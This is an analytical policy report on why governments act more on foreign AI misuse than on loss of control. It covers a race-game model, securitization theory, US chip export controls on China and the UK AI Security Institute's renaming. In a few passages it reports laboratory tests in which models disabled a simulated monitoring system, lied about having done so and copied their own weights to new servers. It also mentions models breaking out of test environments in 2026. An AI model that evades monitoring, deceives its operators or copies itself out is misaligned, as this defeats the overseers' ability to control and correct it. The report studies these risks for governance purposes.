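# AI misuse, loss of control and national rivalry: what explains government priorities

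## Two accounts of AI danger and what each asks of a government

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now write software, carry out long tasks with little supervision and answer expert-level questions in science. The most capable general models at any given time are called frontier models, and a few companies, most of them in the United States and China, build them. Governments have two worries about these models. Terrorists, criminals or hostile states could use them to do harm, and the models themselves could act against the intentions of the companies that build and run them and be hard to stop.

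Governments have acted more readily on the risk that foreign enemies will misuse AI than on the risk of losing control of the models themselves. A common explanation is political convenience, the degree to which a risk's remedies fit what a government already wants to do. The remedies for misuse by foreign enemies are to deny them the technology and stay ahead of them, which a government competing with a rival state wants to do anyway. The remedies for loss of control include slowing, limiting or halting the development or release of AI by the government's own companies, perhaps while the rival's companies carry on. The explanation is plausible but hard to check, because officials seldom admit to such motives and several more ordinary explanations predict much the same behaviour.

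### Misuse and loss of control

Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm. For instance, attackers have sent AI-generated voice messages impersonating senior US officials to win targets' trust and then gain access to accounts, information or money. The Federal Bureau of Investigation has recorded such campaigns since April 2025, according to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a survey of AI risks by the World Internet Conference, an international body based in Beijing.

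Loss of control is an AI system acting against the intentions of its developers and operators in ways they cannot reliably stop or correct. For example, an AI agent, a system that plans and carries out tasks with tools such as a web browser, could keep working after its operators order it to stop because it has already copied itself to servers they do not run. Researchers have produced parts of this behavior in staged laboratory tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science by more than 100 independent experts, describes tests in which models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated monitoring system and then made false statements about what they had done. In at least one study, researchers presented a model with code and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) as its own, and it copied them to new servers. The models in these tests usually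 failed in basic ways or got caught.

The experts use a stricter definition, under which loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. They concluded that current systems could not cause this, because agents lost track of long tasks and could not reliably pass the identity checks required to rent computing power. Their evidence stops in December 2025. The World Internet Conference notes that in the summer of 2026 frontier models broke out of their test environments and affected real systems. The strict definition excludes an agent that breaks out of a test if its makers then shut it down, but the broader one includes that agent if they could not reliably have stopped it while it ran. Much of the dispute over how good the evidence is comes from people using different definitions.

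Loss of control in the strict sense requires a system that is able to undermine oversight, tends to use that ability, and has the opportunity to do so, such as through access to cloud computers or permission to run code. A government can address each condition by requiring tests for the ability, funding research on the tendency, and writing rules about what access an agent may have. It can also require operators to keep a way to take over, roll back or shut down a system, or it can slow AI development until methods of control improve. These measures vary greatly in cost, but nearly all of them apply to developers in the government's own country.

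Some people would drop the distinction between misuse and loss of control. *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a talk that drew on research at OpenAI, pointed out that misuse of an agent will consist of telling it to do something harmful by itself, and that what follows will look the same as if the agent had started on its own. The defences also overlap. Monitoring users requires much of the same machinery as monitoring models, and finding a model that changes its behaviour on a hidden trigger is a similar technical problem whether an attacker planted the trigger or training produced it by accident. This is a good argument about engineering, but it matters less for politics, because blame depends on whether someone gave the order. A government can treat a foreign actor who gave it as an enemy, but if nobody did, the government is dealing with a faulty product from a company in its own jurisdiction.

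### The two threats inside misuse

"Misuse" also covers two threats that need different remedies. A hostile state has its own scientists and computing power, and often its own models, so a safeguard inside a foreign company's chatbot will not hold it back for long. The lack of an input it cannot make, such as the most advanced chips, might hold it back. This is why governments impose export controls and want to stay ahead, so that their own defences improve faster than the other side's attacks.

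Terrorists and ordinary criminals mostly depend on models that others have built, so a government can act at the points where they get help. It can require developers to train models to refuse dangerous requests and to watch for users who try to get around the refusals. It can require companies that make DNA to order to check who is asking and to compare each requested sequence with those of dangerous pathogens. It can also limit openly released models, whose weights anyone may download. Developers cannot recall such a model, and users can remove its safeguards fairly easily and run it without being monitored. But open models are valuable to researchers and to firms without much money.

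The two threats can even call for opposite policies. *Reframing AGI Threat Models* uses the example of biological weapons. Fear of terrorists with a downloaded model is a reason to restrict open release. But military programmes have probably produced most of the worst bioweapons, and militaries will have capable AI whether or not anyone publishes it. Someone who fears states above all might want more open models, because defenders can use them.

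Responses to these threats also burden different companies. Export controls reduce chipmakers' sales, sometimes by a lot, but they do not slow domestic AI developers and may help them. Safeguards, screening and limits on open release directly burden domestic industry. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) uses safeguards and screening as examples of how a state protecting itself from AI-assisted bioweapons could make other countries safer too. Some measures address more than one threat. For example, a rule requiring AI companies to guard their model weights against Chinese theft is motivated by rivalry, but it restricts domestic firms and also protects the weights from criminals.

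Misuse by hostile states is a foreign danger, but other people who misuse AI may be at home or abroad. Domestic fraud doesn't help a government that wants to draw attention to a foreign rival. Anyone who argues that governments focus on misuse because it is convenient therefore has to examine whether they act on foreign misuse, domestic misuse or both.

### Why a government that fears loss of control might still race

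A small worked example shows how rivalry could hold back even a worried government. All its numbers are invented.

Suppose two governments, each with AI developers, decide whether to race or to restrain. Each values a lead at +10, parity at 0 and falling behind at −10. Loss of control would be worth −100 to each, whichever side's model caused it. Each side that races raises the chance of loss of control by 5 percentage points, which lowers each government's expected payoff by 5.

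If both countries race, neither gains a lead and the chance of disaster is 10 per cent, so each ends up with −10. If only one races, it gains 10 from its lead but has an expected loss of 5 from the risk of disaster, for a total of +5. The other loses 10 by falling behind and has the same expected loss of 5, because its restraint doesn't make the rival's model safer, for a total of −15. If both hold back, each gets 0.

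| Payoff to the government choosing | Rival races | Rival restrains |
|---|---|---|
| It races | −10 | +5 |
| It restrains | −15 | 0 |

Racing scores 5 higher than not racing in both columns. Both governments therefore race and score −10 each, although each would have scored 0 if neither had raced. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

In this model, a government would stop racing on its own only if it believed each racer added more than 10 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. If each racer adds *p* points, racing against a rival that races gives −2*p*, while restraint gives −10 − *p*. Against a rival that restrains, racing gives 10 − *p* and restraint gives 0. Racing is therefore better by 10 − *p* in both cases. At 9 points each, two racers create an 18 per cent chance of catastrophe and each expects −18, but stopping alone would give −19. A government may keep racing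 despite this risk because it gets the whole benefit of the lead but counts only its own share of the damage.

The result depends on the stakes. If losing control does damage of 1,000 instead of 100, the threshold drops to one point, so a government that took human extinction seriously ought to stop quite early. A government's decision to race therefore reveals a little about its beliefs, since it must think that its own contribution to the risk, multiplied by the damage, is worth less than the lead. If falling behind instead means a loss of 30, while a lead is still worth 10, the best policy for any *p* between 10 and 30 is to copy the rival. Each government would then hold back if it were sure the other would, and they keep racing because they doubt each other. Published models of technology races, some of which *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews, add features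 such as uncertainty and first-mover advantages.

By comparison, a measure against misuse that costs 1 and saves 2, such as a check on orders for synthetic DNA, leaves the government 1 better off in every cell of the table. The government can see that it is worthwhile without knowing the rival's plans. But limits on open models, another measure against misuse, save much less if developers in the rival country release equivalent models.

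A government that does not act on loss of control may therefore still believe the risk is real. In September 2023 Oliver Dowden, then the UK's deputy prime minister, told the United Nations General Assembly that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) compares his words with laws that deal piecemeal with privacy, consumer safety and discrimination but do not address extinction. The gap could reflect insincerity, but the payoff table shows that a sincere government might behave in the same way.

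The example leaves out the options between racing and restraint. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, recall that American engineers worked out formal limits on nuclear risk during an arms race with the Soviet Union. Chauncey Starr, who had worked on the Manhattan Project, proposed that nuclear power should expose the public to a risk of no more than about one death a year for every 10,000 people. Rivalry did not rule out strict safety rules then, and Khlaaf and Myers West object that AI companies now invoke an arms race to loosen them. The precedent is weaker than it looks because the two sides were not racing to build power stations, but it does show that a country can adopt some safety measures without falling behind. A rule that companies must report every case of a model exceeding its permissions could cost 1 and save 2, like the DNA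 check, and a government that believes in the danger should want it whatever the rival does.

### Other explanations for the same pattern

Officials may doubt the risk of losing control of AI. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some experts consider loss of control implausible and others consider extinction possible, so a sceptical minister can find credible experts who share that doubt.

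There may be better evidence for the danger of misuse than for loss of control. The World Internet Conference finds that crime, false information and failures in critical systems have already caused tangible harm, while the conditions that could trigger catastrophic risks, including loss of control, remain "insufficiently understood".

Counter-terrorism and export-control agencies already have staff, budgets and legal powers, and they will quickly take on new dangers that resemble their existing work, such as AI misuse. No ministry has decades of experience in keeping AI systems under human control.

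*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), an article on the idea of an AI race, shows that major AI companies lobbied in the language of national security when the US government asked for views on its AI Action Plan. It argues that this language makes regulation very hard to defend.

These explanations overlap with one another and with the political one. An official who dislikes a remedy may come to doubt the problem, which psychologists call solution aversion. The evidence also depends partly on media attention. The World Internet Conference cites a monitor run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, which counted about 2,700 AI incidents and hazards reported in the media in 2024, about 4,600 in 2025, and more than 4,600 in the first eight months of 2026. Victims of deepfake fraud talk to journalists, but a model's misbehavior inside a company becomes public mainly when the company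 chooses to publish it. The evidence for misuse is probably stronger than the evidence for loss of control, but these counts overstate the difference.

### How a danger becomes a security matter

The choice between the two dangers also depends on framing, which means describing a problem so that one source of danger, and therefore one kind of remedy, stands out. In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde described a particularly consequential kind of framing, securitization, by which an issue comes to count as a matter of security. Someone with authority declares that something people value, usually the state, faces a threat to its survival that justifies measures outside normal politics, such as secrecy or emergency powers. The theorists treat the declaration as an act in itself, which E-International Relations' student introduction, *Securitisation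 Theory*, compares to making a promise or naming a ship. It works only if the audience accepts it. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025), which applies the theory to advanced AI, points out that legislatures and publics have to tolerate the extraordinary response.

Securitization theory describes the same steps whether the danger is real or imaginary and whether the official acts from fear or calculation, so it is of limited use in explaining motives. It is more useful for predicting which dangers will be easy to present as matters of security, usually those that involve an enemy. *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025), from the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, notes that English speakers use "security" when they fear an attack and "safety" when the thing itself may be faulty, as with aircraft. The group compares looking only at misuse to worrying about who the pilot is while ignoring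 whether the plane is sound.

Loss of control fits the pattern badly. It threatens humanity, which has no government, and its source may be a company that the government would like to see win. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells cite Nathan Alexander Sears's argument that attempts to securitize dangers to all humanity have failed mainly because rivalry leads the great powers to put their own security first. Buzan and Wæver had already argued in 2009 that states and civilizations hold up better than humanity as things to be protected, perhaps because they face a more clearly defined "other".

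Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells tested some of this by coding 25 American texts from government bodies, scientific organisations and the press. The 2019 report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, mentions China 696 times. "Militarization" accounts for 10.67 per cent of the codes they assigned to it and "regulation" for 3.34 per cent. For President Biden's 2023 executive order, the figures are 1.60 and 20.32 per cent. Most of the scientists' statements present humanity as the thing at risk. The sample is small and purely American, and the two government documents come from different administrations as well as different institutions, so comparing them cannot show which difference matters more. Still, a defence-minded commission and a White House policy office described the same technology so differently that their mandates seem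 a likely cause. That supports the explanation based on existing agencies at least as much as the one based on convenience.

Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, measured which words cluster together in official texts on AI from 2023 to 2025. "Safety" is closest to "health" in the European Union's documents and to "robustness" in American ones, while its Chinese counterpart *anquan*, which means both safety and security, is closest to "stability". On their reading, each system treats the new danger as a kind of problem it already knows how to govern, and rivalry alone cannot explain the differences. But word patterns are indirect evidence, because a government that had chosen its priorities for other reasons would still write its rules in its usual language.

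### Four tests, and what could spoil them

The explanations are easier to tell apart in cases where they predict different behaviour. One test is whether a government takes steps against loss of control, such as incident reporting, that would give no ground to a rival. A second is whether it keeps its measures against misuse when they hurt its own companies. A third is whether its priorities change once loss of control shows up in real incidents. A fourth is whether governments with no lead to protect act more readily on loss of control than those ahead in the race.

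| Test | Political convenience | Officials doubt the risk | Misuse has better evidence | Agencies already exist | Industry lobbies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap measures | Takes them | Skips them, or takes them for show | Takes those that gather evidence | Takes those an agency can absorb | Takes those that cost companies nothing |
| Costly measures | Keeps those that hold back the rival, drops others | Keeps them | Keeps them | Keeps them, out of routine | Loosens them |
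| New evidence | Still avoids restraint | Moves if the incidents persuade | Moves | Moves slowly, through existing powers | Settles for voluntary promises |
| Position | Those without a lead act more | No pattern by position | No pattern by position | Pattern follows the agencies | Those without large developers act more |

None of these tests is conclusive. Even light measures usually have some downside, because a week of testing causes a week's delay, and a measure with no downside may be only symbolic. Many measures also serve two purposes. By testing whether a model can break into computers, a government learns both what criminals could do with it and what the model might do unprompted, so the details of the testing matter, especially whether anyone checks for models that evade oversight. The absence of a measure is more informative than its presence, because a government that will not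 even ask for reports either doubts the danger or has given way to companies that dislike reporting.

Export controls are the most obvious costly measure to examine, but they are ambiguous evidence of a government's motives. A government that keeps them while its chipmakers lose money may sincerely fear what a hostile state would do with the chips, or may just want the rival to lose. Safeguards against terrorists are better evidence of sincere fear, since they burden domestic firms and do nothing to a rival. Dropping an export control is also ambiguous, because a government that sincerely feared misuse would drop it too if the rival had learned to make the chips itself.

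Officials can mistake evidence of one danger for evidence of another. If an AI agent breaks into another company's systems, they can classify the incident as a cyberattack, for which they already have agencies, powers and a vocabulary, and respond as though a person had done it. Timing also makes a government's response hard to interpret. Executive orders take weeks and statutes take years, so a limited response after three months could reflect indifference or just the normal pace of legislation.

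The test of position is the easiest to misread. In the worked example, a country too far behind to catch up gets −10 for its position whether it races or not, and racing would only add its own 5 points of risk, so the country loses nothing by restraint. When such a government passes a strict law on loss of control, it may be no more convinced of the danger than Washington or Beijing and have less to give up. It probably also has few large AI developers, so weak lobbying predicts the same law. A better comparison follows one government over time. If a country acquires a promising developer of its own and then softens its rules, with no change in the evidence, belief is a poor explanation of the rules it had before. Even then, lobbying by the new company might explain the change, unless the government softened only the rules that slowed the country against a rival.

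## US controls on chip exports to China

Since October 2022 the United States has limited China's access to the advanced chips used to train and run frontier models. American firms, above all Nvidia, design the best of these chips, and the limits cost them sales in a very large market. The controls are therefore a suitable case for testing government priorities by looking at costly measures.

### How the controls work

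The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, writes and administers the rules. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a licence to send listed chips, or the machines that make advanced chips, to China. Americans also needed a licence to help Chinese factories make advanced chips. BIS reviewed most applications under a "presumption of denial", meaning that officials refused unless the applicant gave a strong reason to approve. It expected about 1,600 extra applications a year.

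BIS decides which chips to list mainly by their total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly the number of trillions of operations a chip performs each second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. A chip that does 100 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores 1,600. The 2022 rule covered chips that were both fast and could exchange data quickly with other chips, so Nvidia made versions for China with slower connections.

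In October 2023 BIS closed that gap. It dropped the connection test, as the National Law Review explains, and added a measure called performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area. This catches small, efficient chips whose individual TPP is too low to count but which a buyer could combine in large numbers. According to Export Compliance Daily, a trade newsletter, the revised rule covered chips with a TPP as low as 1,600 if their performance density was high enough.

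Factories in Taiwan make most of the chips in question, so BIS also needed power over goods that never enter the United States. It gets this power from its foreign direct product rules. A chip made abroad falls under American law if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if the factory's essential equipment is such a product. The seller then needs a licence if it knows the chip is going to China. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses American tools, so few suppliers fall outside the rules.

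### From refusal to licensed sales

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion rule, which aimed to stop Chinese firms from getting advanced chips through third countries. It required licences for these chips worldwide, with exemptions for approved buyers, and for the first time it controlled the weights of some AI models. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS formally withdrew it in November 2026, according to *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight.

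The next dispute was over the H20, a chip Nvidia designed to fall within the limits. It is weaker than Nvidia's best chips but good at inference, or running a trained model. The Trump administration blocked its sale to China in April 2025 and let sales resume that summer. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) credits the reversal to personal lobbying by Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, who told the president that America gains more if China depends on American chips than if it has to do without them.

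On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that he would also allow sales of the much stronger Nvidia H200 and a comparable AMD chip in exchange for a 25 per cent fee to the US government, according to the legal analysis site JD Supra. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January. Officials now decide case by case on chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000, more than four times the 4,800 threshold above which the 2023 rule covered every chip regardless of its density. The government collects the fee through an import duty. Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026) explains that chips made abroad would presumably face a 25 per cent tariff when they enter the United States, before their export to China.

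By 11 May 2026, BIS had approved the sale of 879,868 such chips to companies with Chinese ties, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell. These figures come from a House committee report described in PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). Approval does not mean the chips were sold, and Nvidia called its actual shipments "limited".

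Chinese firms could also use better chips than the H200 by renting computing power from data centres in other countries, a service that BIS had advised was not an export. BIS changed course on 15 November 2026. The new rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to any data centre worldwide that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total, or about 570 chips at the 21,000 ceiling. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that the requirement can also apply to chips already installed, if the data centre later begins to sell that much computing power to Chinese customers.

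Trump administration officials had argued over this rule for months. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, the secretary of state and the trade representative wanted it, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred looser limits, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026). Bessent won days after Huang resigned over his relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese firms. On 20 November, after the president's summit with Xi Jinping, Bessent told CNBC that "the proper chip restrictions are in place", meaning that sales of older chips needed no further limits. Nvidia had by then stopped shipping the H200 to China, but the policy allowing the sales stayed in force.

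### The reasons officials gave

| Date | Change | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for advanced chips and the machines that make them | China's military modernisation, weapons of mass destruction, surveillance |
| October 2023 | Density measure replaces the connection test | Chips below the old limits could still train AI with military uses |
| December 2024 | Limits on the fast memory that AI chips need | Delaying China's advanced AI and its own chip industry |
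| January 2025 | AI Diffusion rule | Weapons of mass destruction, cyber operations, mass surveillance |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case licences for the H200 | Keeping America's technological superiority |
| November 2026 | Limits on remote access | Closing a way around the existing controls |

BIS gave its most detailed reasons for the controls in 2022. It wrote that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, run autonomous systems for electronic warfare and improve calculations for nuclear and hypersonic weapons. It also objected to the use of AI to monitor Chinese citizens. The 2022 explanation does not mention cyberattacks, but in January 2025 the White House warned in a fact sheet on the Diffusion rule that powerful AI "in the wrong hands" could support offensive cyber operations. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent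 Rules* summarises the reason for the December 2024 rules as delaying China's AI development. That is closer to plain rivalry, because a delay would affect civilian uses such as hospitals as well as the army.

Loss of control is not among these reasons. The omission is weak evidence of indifference, because export law concerns what foreigners might do with American goods. The statute behind the rules requires BIS to watch for nuclear devices, missiles, chemical and biological weapons and foreign military intelligence. BIS had put Chinese supercomputing centres on a restricted list as early as 2015, over suspected nuclear weapons work. An agency with that history would describe AI chips as weapons inputs whatever political leaders wanted, so the 2022 wording fits the explanation based on existing agencies quite well.

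It is still a little surprising that officials did not cite loss of control. In the worked example in the previous section, each racer adds to the risk of catastrophe for both sides, so a government that feared loss of control would be safer if it slowed its rival. The US government could have used that fear to justify the chip controls without restricting any American developer. If officials ignored loss of control only because its remedies are inconvenient, they had no reason to ignore it here. They may have doubted the danger, or seen that the same argument would soon apply to American companies.

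The idea of restricting chip exports came partly from people who worried about AI safety. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, an essay strongly opposed to the controls, traces it to researchers who thought AI could be governed through computing power. They were first concerned with misuse in general, including by terrorists. According to the essay, the focus narrowed to China in 2021 and 2022. This shift fits the convenience explanation, although China was also the one rival that could use chips on that scale.

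### Applying the test of costly measures

The Biden administration repeatedly tightened its controls despite the cost to American firms. Fear of misuse and rivalry with China explain that equally well. The Trump administration's decisions are more informative about motive because it loosened some controls.

The H20 reversal took only a few months under a single president. Lutnick explained it on CNBC by saying that America wanted to "sell the Chinese enough that their developers get addicted to the American technology stack". The stack is the chips, software and services that developers build on. On this view, selling chips is a way of competing with China. Developers who write programs for American chips find it expensive to switch, and Chinese chipmakers lose revenue that would pay for better products. Washington also keeps the power to cut off supplies later.

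Security experts and former officials from Trump's first term wrote to Lutnick that the decision was "a strategic misstep" that endangered America's military and economic edge. Chips already in Chinese data centres keep working after a cut-off, so the US has less leverage over buyers than it might seem. China can also respond to plans that the US states publicly. Chinese officials took offence at the word "addicted" and told developers not to buy the H20, and a few weeks later the country's internet regulator banned purchases of all Nvidia chips, according to Phenomenal World. In January 2026 David Sacks, the president's AI adviser and a leading advocate of the sales, said that China was "rejecting" the H200 too (Roy, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*, Bloomberg). However, the licence applications covered 3.4 million chips, which suggests that Chinese companies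 still wanted them regardless of Beijing's preference.

The conditions on H200 sales show that the administration was protecting America's chip supply and its lead. Sellers must certify that exports will not delay American orders or take up factory capacity that American customers need, and shipments to China may not exceed half of what American buyers have received. An independent laboratory checks how powerful the chips are. The conditions that address misuse are a ban on military users and a requirement that buyers screen their own customers. But BIS had argued in 2022 that China's policy of merging civilian and military industry made it hard to tell who would end up using an item, which made checks on end use less effective. By May 2026, BIS had approved 272,000 chips for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and the carmaker BYD, all companies that the Pentagon links to the Chinese military.

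Fear that a hostile state would misuse AI cannot by itself explain these sales. An official who sincerely held this fear might still have supported them, arguing that the H200 was no longer Nvidia's best chip or that China would soon make its own equivalent. The approvals for companies on the Pentagon's list are harder to defend on those grounds.

The convenience explanation also fits poorly, because it predicts that a government will keep the controls that hold back its rival, and the US relaxed two of them. Industry lobbying better explains the H20 decision, but the remote-access rule passed even though it hurt Nvidia's customers, just after Nvidia had lost much of its standing in Washington. Trade diplomacy also mattered. The Los Angeles Times reports that Trump's efforts to win over Xi had slowed the remote-access rule. Asked about the split among his advisers, Trump said that one view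 was "you don't want to insult China".

Trump's decisions give little support to a version of the convenience explanation in which he wanted to beat China, trade with it and help a friendly company, and each decision served one of these aims. That version may be true, but it would have fitted the opposite decisions equally well.

### Whether denial can prevent misuse

In her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse*, Helen Toner questions whether denying people the technology can be the main answer to misuse. Toner is a former member of OpenAI's board and a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Her criticism comes from a centre whose former staff helped drive the Biden administration's controls, according to the Cairo Review.

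Toner argues that the first company to build a model with a dangerous ability spends heavily on it, but that better chips and training methods then make the ability cheaper to reproduce each year, until small groups can afford it. Preventing this would require governments to supervise more and more ordinary computing, which she considers unrealistic and authoritarian.

Suppose, for illustration, that a model costs $100 million to train today and that this cost falls by two-thirds each year. Training it would cost about $1.2 million after four years and about $140,000 after six. An export control that tripled the cost for a buyer would delay that buyer by one year, and one that raised it tenfold would delay the buyer by about two years, but neither would keep the model out of reach permanently.

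Toner calls the time between when an ability first appears and when it spreads widely an "adaptation buffer", and she wants governments to use it to make society harder to attack. For example, they could make sure that companies screen orders for synthetic DNA, or help software makers find and fix flaws using the same models that attackers will later have.

Her case is strongest against criminals and terrorists, who have to wait for prices to fall. China can afford the early prices, so against China a delay mostly affects who is ahead. Her case is weakest where defences take longer to build than the buffer lasts. A software company can repair a flaw in weeks, but a country may need years to prepare for an engineered disease. Chip controls at best lengthen the buffer, and domestic companies and agencies have to do most of the work of using it. A government that tightened chip controls while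 neglecting DNA screening would be acting as if it cared more about rivalry with China than about biological attack.

### Whether a lead makes restraint easier

The same question about time arises with loss of control. Supporters of the controls argue that a country far ahead has time to be careful. Suppose, again with invented figures, that American developers lead by three months and making a new model safe takes six months of extra work. They cannot do the work without falling behind. If chip controls stretch the lead to twelve months, they can do it and still be six months ahead. In the earlier payoff table, a government that restrained alone lost 10 for falling behind, and a long enough lead removes that loss. According to the Cairo Review, Anthropic, an AI company founded with a focus on safety, has come to see control of computing power as a practical way to enforce safety measures.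 In March 2025 it urged the White House to keep strict controls on chip exports to China.

The export rules do not require anyone to use the US lead over China for safety. If two American developers are a month apart, the one in front cannot spend six months on safety work without losing its place to the other, even if China is two years behind. Only an agreement between the companies or a domestic law could let them use the country's lead to be more cautious, and the export rules provide neither. Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that "whoever wins superintelligence, wins", and a president who thinks so has little reason to give up any of the lead. Controls can make restraint easier for a government that already wants it.

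Controls may also shorten the US lead in the long run by pushing China to build its own chip industry. Phenomenal World judges them at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it, and points to R1, a cheap and capable model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* (Werner, 2024) describes a feedback loop in which American talk of a winner-take-all race persuades China to speed up, which then seems to justify the talk. Werner cites the $47.5 billion chipmaking fund that China announced in May 2024.

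This evidence is mixed. The fund was the third of its kind in a decade, so China was subsidising chips well before 2022. A House committee concluded that DeepSeek had bought restricted Nvidia chips through intermediaries in Singapore. If so, R1 reflects poor enforcement as much as Chinese ingenuity. In November 2026, Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, still called the restrictions "the key obstacle to China's AI progress". Controls could well slow China for some years but leave it with a stronger chip industry afterwards. In that case, a government that planned to use its lead for safety would have to do so early.

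The remaining objection is that export controls undermine trust. If neither side can make AI safe alone, both will need to agree on limits, and the Cairo Review argues that trying to hold China back rules out such an agreement. Zilan Qian, who writes on AI policy, has objected to calling export controls "AI safety" because Chinese researchers then suspect that safety is a cover for containment. In reply, *Export Controls Are AI Safety*, an essay in the newsletter Silicon Ranch, accepts that the controls create winners and losers but argues that fewer holders of powerful AI means less risk. It adds that the government can restrict chips while independent groups work with Chinese researchers. Washington and Beijing held talks on AI within days of the remote-access rule, so controls do not prevent contact, although the talks had yet to produce much.

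Silicon Ranch also doubts that safety requires holding back Chinese frontier models yet, because it considers current models well short of dangerous. It suggests that the United States could stop selling chips to China altogether and give Chinese companies broad access to rented computing power, with monitoring for dangerous uses. An American supplier can monitor or switch off a chip it rents out, but not one it has sold. In November 2026 Washington restricted rentals to Chinese companies and kept its policy of allowing H200 sales.

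## The UK's AI Safety Institute becomes the AI Security Institute

Unlike export controls, which cost American chipmakers sales, some measures against loss of control cost companies almost nothing. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to test frontier models and study their risks. In February 2025 the Labour government renamed it the AI Security Institute. Some critics concluded that ministers now cared more about people who misuse AI and less about the models themselves. The institute's work and funding since then can be used to check whether they were right.

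### The founding remit

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) set out the institute's remit, which covered both safety and security, in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). Its mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity from rapid and unexpected advances in AI". DSIT planned tests in four areas: abilities that could help attackers as well as scientists, effects on society such as biased outputs, the strength of safeguards, and loss of control. For loss of control, the institute would test whether a model could deceive its operators, copy itself or adapt when people tried to intervene.

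The UK government's press release *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* described humanity losing control of AI completely as "the most unlikely but extreme risk". Loss of control was therefore formally part of the institute's remit from the start.

DSIT did not make the institute a regulator. The institute would not certify any system as safe or decide whether a company could release a model, and companies would share information with it voluntarily.

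### What the new name covered

Peter Kyle, then secretary of state for science, innovation and technology, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, linked the name to "serious AI risks with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It gained a criminal misuse team, run jointly with the Home Office, and was to work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory.

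The release does not mention loss of control. Kyle spoke of protecting citizens from people who would "use AI against our institutions, democratic values, and way of life", which seems to describe hostile states. But fraud and child abuse are mostly ordinary crime, so political convenience doesn't explain why they were on the list.

Ten days later Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science and technology committee. He repeated the list and explained that other DSIT programmes dealt with bias. He also said he had told the institute to test models "wherever they come from, open or closed", which would include Chinese ones. In his last paragraph he cited the 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* and wrote that risks might come "from the models themselves". He said ministers did not yet know the extent of these risks, but "we cannot afford to ignore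 them". The government therefore still counted loss of control among the institute's concerns, though it said so in this letter and not in the public announcement.

The government told anyone worried about the change that the institute's work "won't change". In a written statement to Parliament, Kyle said the new name better reflected "the priorities that they have always focused on". That was untrue of bias, which was part of one of the institute's four test areas in 2023.

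On the day of the announcement, the Center for AI Policy warned of a "potentially dangerous narrowing of focus" to harms with a clear perpetrator. It pointed out that an AI system running a power grid or a water supply could fail disastrously without any attacker, though it acknowledged that the institute might be changing only its name. The group urged the US government to keep working on both kinds of risk if it followed the UK's example. The US renamed its own institute that June.

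Khlaaf (2025), chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, objected on grounds of military use rather than loss of control. She took the partnership with the defence laboratory as a sign that Britain was turning towards military use of frontier models. She worried that superficial testing "under the banner of security" would lead to these systems being approved before they were ready, and she wanted evaluators kept apart from industry partnerships. The government had announced the new name in the same press release as an agreement with Anthropic, one of the companies whose models the institute tests.

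### What the institute did under the new name

After the renaming the institute published its priorities in the AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*. They match the 2023 plan fairly closely.

| Test areas planned in 2023 | Nearest equivalents after the renaming |
|---|---|
| Abilities useful to attackers | Cyber misuse, criminal misuse, dual-use science |
| Effects on society, including bias | Societal resilience, human influence |
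| Strength of safeguards | A separate safeguards team |
| Loss of control | Autonomous systems |

The definition of "autonomous systems" includes the "misuse of AI systems escalating out of control", so it covers some harms that people start. But the research is mostly about whether models can get around the controls that developers place on them, and whether they tend to try. The team borrows methods from nuclear and aviation safety, such as fault tree analysis, in which engineers start from an accident and work back to the combinations of failures that could cause it.

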